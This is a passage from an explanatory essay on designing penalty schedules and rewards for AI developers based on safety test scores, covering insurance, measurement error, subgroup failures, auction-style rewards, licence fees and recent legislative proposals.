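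Another remedy Shavell considers for firms that can't pay is compulsory insurance, which makes a firm pay for its expected harm in advance. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one. A safety score might help, since an insurer could raise the premium as the score fell. But probably no insurer could cover a loss of €1 trillion.

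Another remedy is to admit only firms with enough assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that this can keep out firms that ought to operate. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant whose owner could pay the expected losses of $100,000 but not the millions that the worst accident would cost. The remaining remedies are direct safety rules, which work only as well as the regulator can write them, and criminal penalties for the people in charge.

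### Objections to the schedule

Nobody knows how much harm each point represents, and the amount may not be constant. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and warns that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 give a principled reason for how they do it.

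One proposal is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. In the proposal's data, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. By this formula, it would answer a harmful request about self-harm once in roughly 90,000 prompts and one for sexual content once in roughly 110. A regulator would then have to weight each kind of request by its severity, and that judgement is as much political as technical.

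The schedule still works when the estimate of harm is moderately wrong. In the three-developer example without random error, charging half the correct amount still gave a lower total than the best threshold fine. A charge ten times too low would leave the total at €27.4 million, close to the €30 million with no penalty, and one ten times too high would raise it to €37.5 million. So the estimate of harm has to be right to within a factor of about two, which may be possible for ordinary chat services but clearly isn't for biological weapons.

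A penalty is harder to design for several scores than for one. Suppose the test has 250 questions on each of four subjects, and a service scores 81 on medical advice and 94 on each of the others. Its average is 90.75, so it pays nothing. The regulator could instead charge for each subject separately, at €250,000 per point. With only 250 questions, a subject's score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the margin has to widen to about 4. The charge then starts at 86, and the service pays €1.25 million for the low medical score that the average hid. The regulator also needs a limit on refusals of harmless questions, as in China's standard.

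Even a score for a single subject can hide a high failure rate among a small group of users. In another of deVadoss's examples, the maximum allowed failure rate is 5%. The system fails 2% of the time for most users, but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its use. It would pass a random test of 400 cases 85% of the time. Checking the small group properly would take about 31,200 random cases, or about 312 drawn from that group, so a regulator has to name the groups it cares about before it writes the test.

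Tests also go out of date as models and attacks improve. deVadoss would give each result an expiry date and end it early if the developer changed the model, its prompts or its tools. Taken literally, that would require some services to take a new test every week. A workable version might let a result last a year or until a major update, and then charge the developer as if it had scored 80 until it took a new test. To keep the standard equally strict when the questions change, the regulator could test an old, unchanged model on both the old and new questions. If the model scored 85 on the old questions and 82 on the new, the new test would be about three points harder, and the 90, 88 and 80 should all drop by three.

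Finally, a formula prevents officials from considering why a service fell short. To restore some of that discretion, the formula could set a starting amount that officials may raise or lower by up to half if they publish their reasons. Developers could still predict most of the penalty. Officials should have less freedom over the suspension line, because a developer close to it will press them hardest to be lenient. A false report needs its own penalty, large enough to remove the gain from misreporting.

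### Paying developers to exceed the standard

The schedule gives developers no reason to go above 90. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward for those that do. It shows that under a pass mark alone, every developer that takes part spends just enough to pass. Under the proposal, the regulator rejects any model below the pass mark, pairs the others at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair, for example with a tax credit or faster approval. The paper calls this an all-pay auction because every developer pays for its safety work whether or not it wins.

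Suppose reaching the pass mark costs 50, on a scale where 100 is the most any developer could gain from selling its model and winning the reward. If developers' valuations are spread evenly, a developer that values the reward at 20 would spend about 55.5. In the simulations, the reward raised spending on safety by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a pass mark alone. The result depends on the assumptions that more spending always raises the score, that the developer and the regulator test on similar data, and that the regulator can measure the score.

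Random error weakens this incentive. A service with a true score of 91.5 would beat one at 91 on a 1,000-question test only about 65% of the time. The contest also brings back a cliff, because a tenth of a point can decide who gets the whole reward, which gives developers good reason to inflate their scores. Bornstein and colleagues offer a smoother version in which each developer's share of the reward depends on how many rivals it beats. With only five or six large developers, the steps between shares would still be big. If points above 90 prevent harm, it is simpler to keep charging the penalty up to a higher score.

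Rewards have an advantage over fines when strict rules drive companies away. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, and leaves out catastrophic risks. In this model, minimum safety levels raise investment in safety, and Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues found. But strict minimums also cut profits, which could slow adoption or make the developer leave the market. Without regulation, the developer may underinvest because its customers receive part of the benefit, so fining only those customers may not correct the problem.

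*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator sets the amounts so that only developers that meet the requirement expect to gain. Suppose the fee is €6 million and the licence is worth €12 million to any service that scores at least 90. A service with a true score of 90 passes 53% of the time, so its licence is worth €6.3 million on average, which is more than the fee. A service with a true score of 89 passes only 17% of the time, so its licence is worth €2 million on average and it stays out. The regulator has less screening to do because developers use what they know about their own models to decide whether to enter, but a compliant service at 90 still fails the test and loses its €6 million fee almost half of the time.

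### Proposals for scaled AI penalties

The 2025 and 2026 proposals described here scale penalties by a developer's conduct or size, not by a formula based on its safety score. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) recommends tiered penalties. A late report would bring a fine that rises for repeat offences. Releasing a model without the required outside testing could bring a larger fine, a halt to some activities or a ban from sectors such as healthcare. A developer that hides risks or falsifies results could lose its licence and be fined a percentage of its worldwide revenue. Ayobami also recommends that the most dangerous models require a licence before release, because penalties after an incident may come too late.

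In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release. Developers that don't comply would face steep penalties, according to MeriTalk. Such a penalty gives developers a reason to have their models tested, and any schedule based on scores needs those tests. But it doesn't distinguish a model that narrowly fails from one that fails badly.

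In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports and summaries of their test results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

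LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models* adds that civil penalties would depend on revenue. Such a fine grows with a developer's ability to pay, which helps with Shavell's problem, but two companies with the same revenue could pay the same amount for very different failures. The power to block a release is close to the hard limit that a dangerous-capability test needs. To work as a hard limit, it would need a published score, set well below the danger level, at which the government must act.
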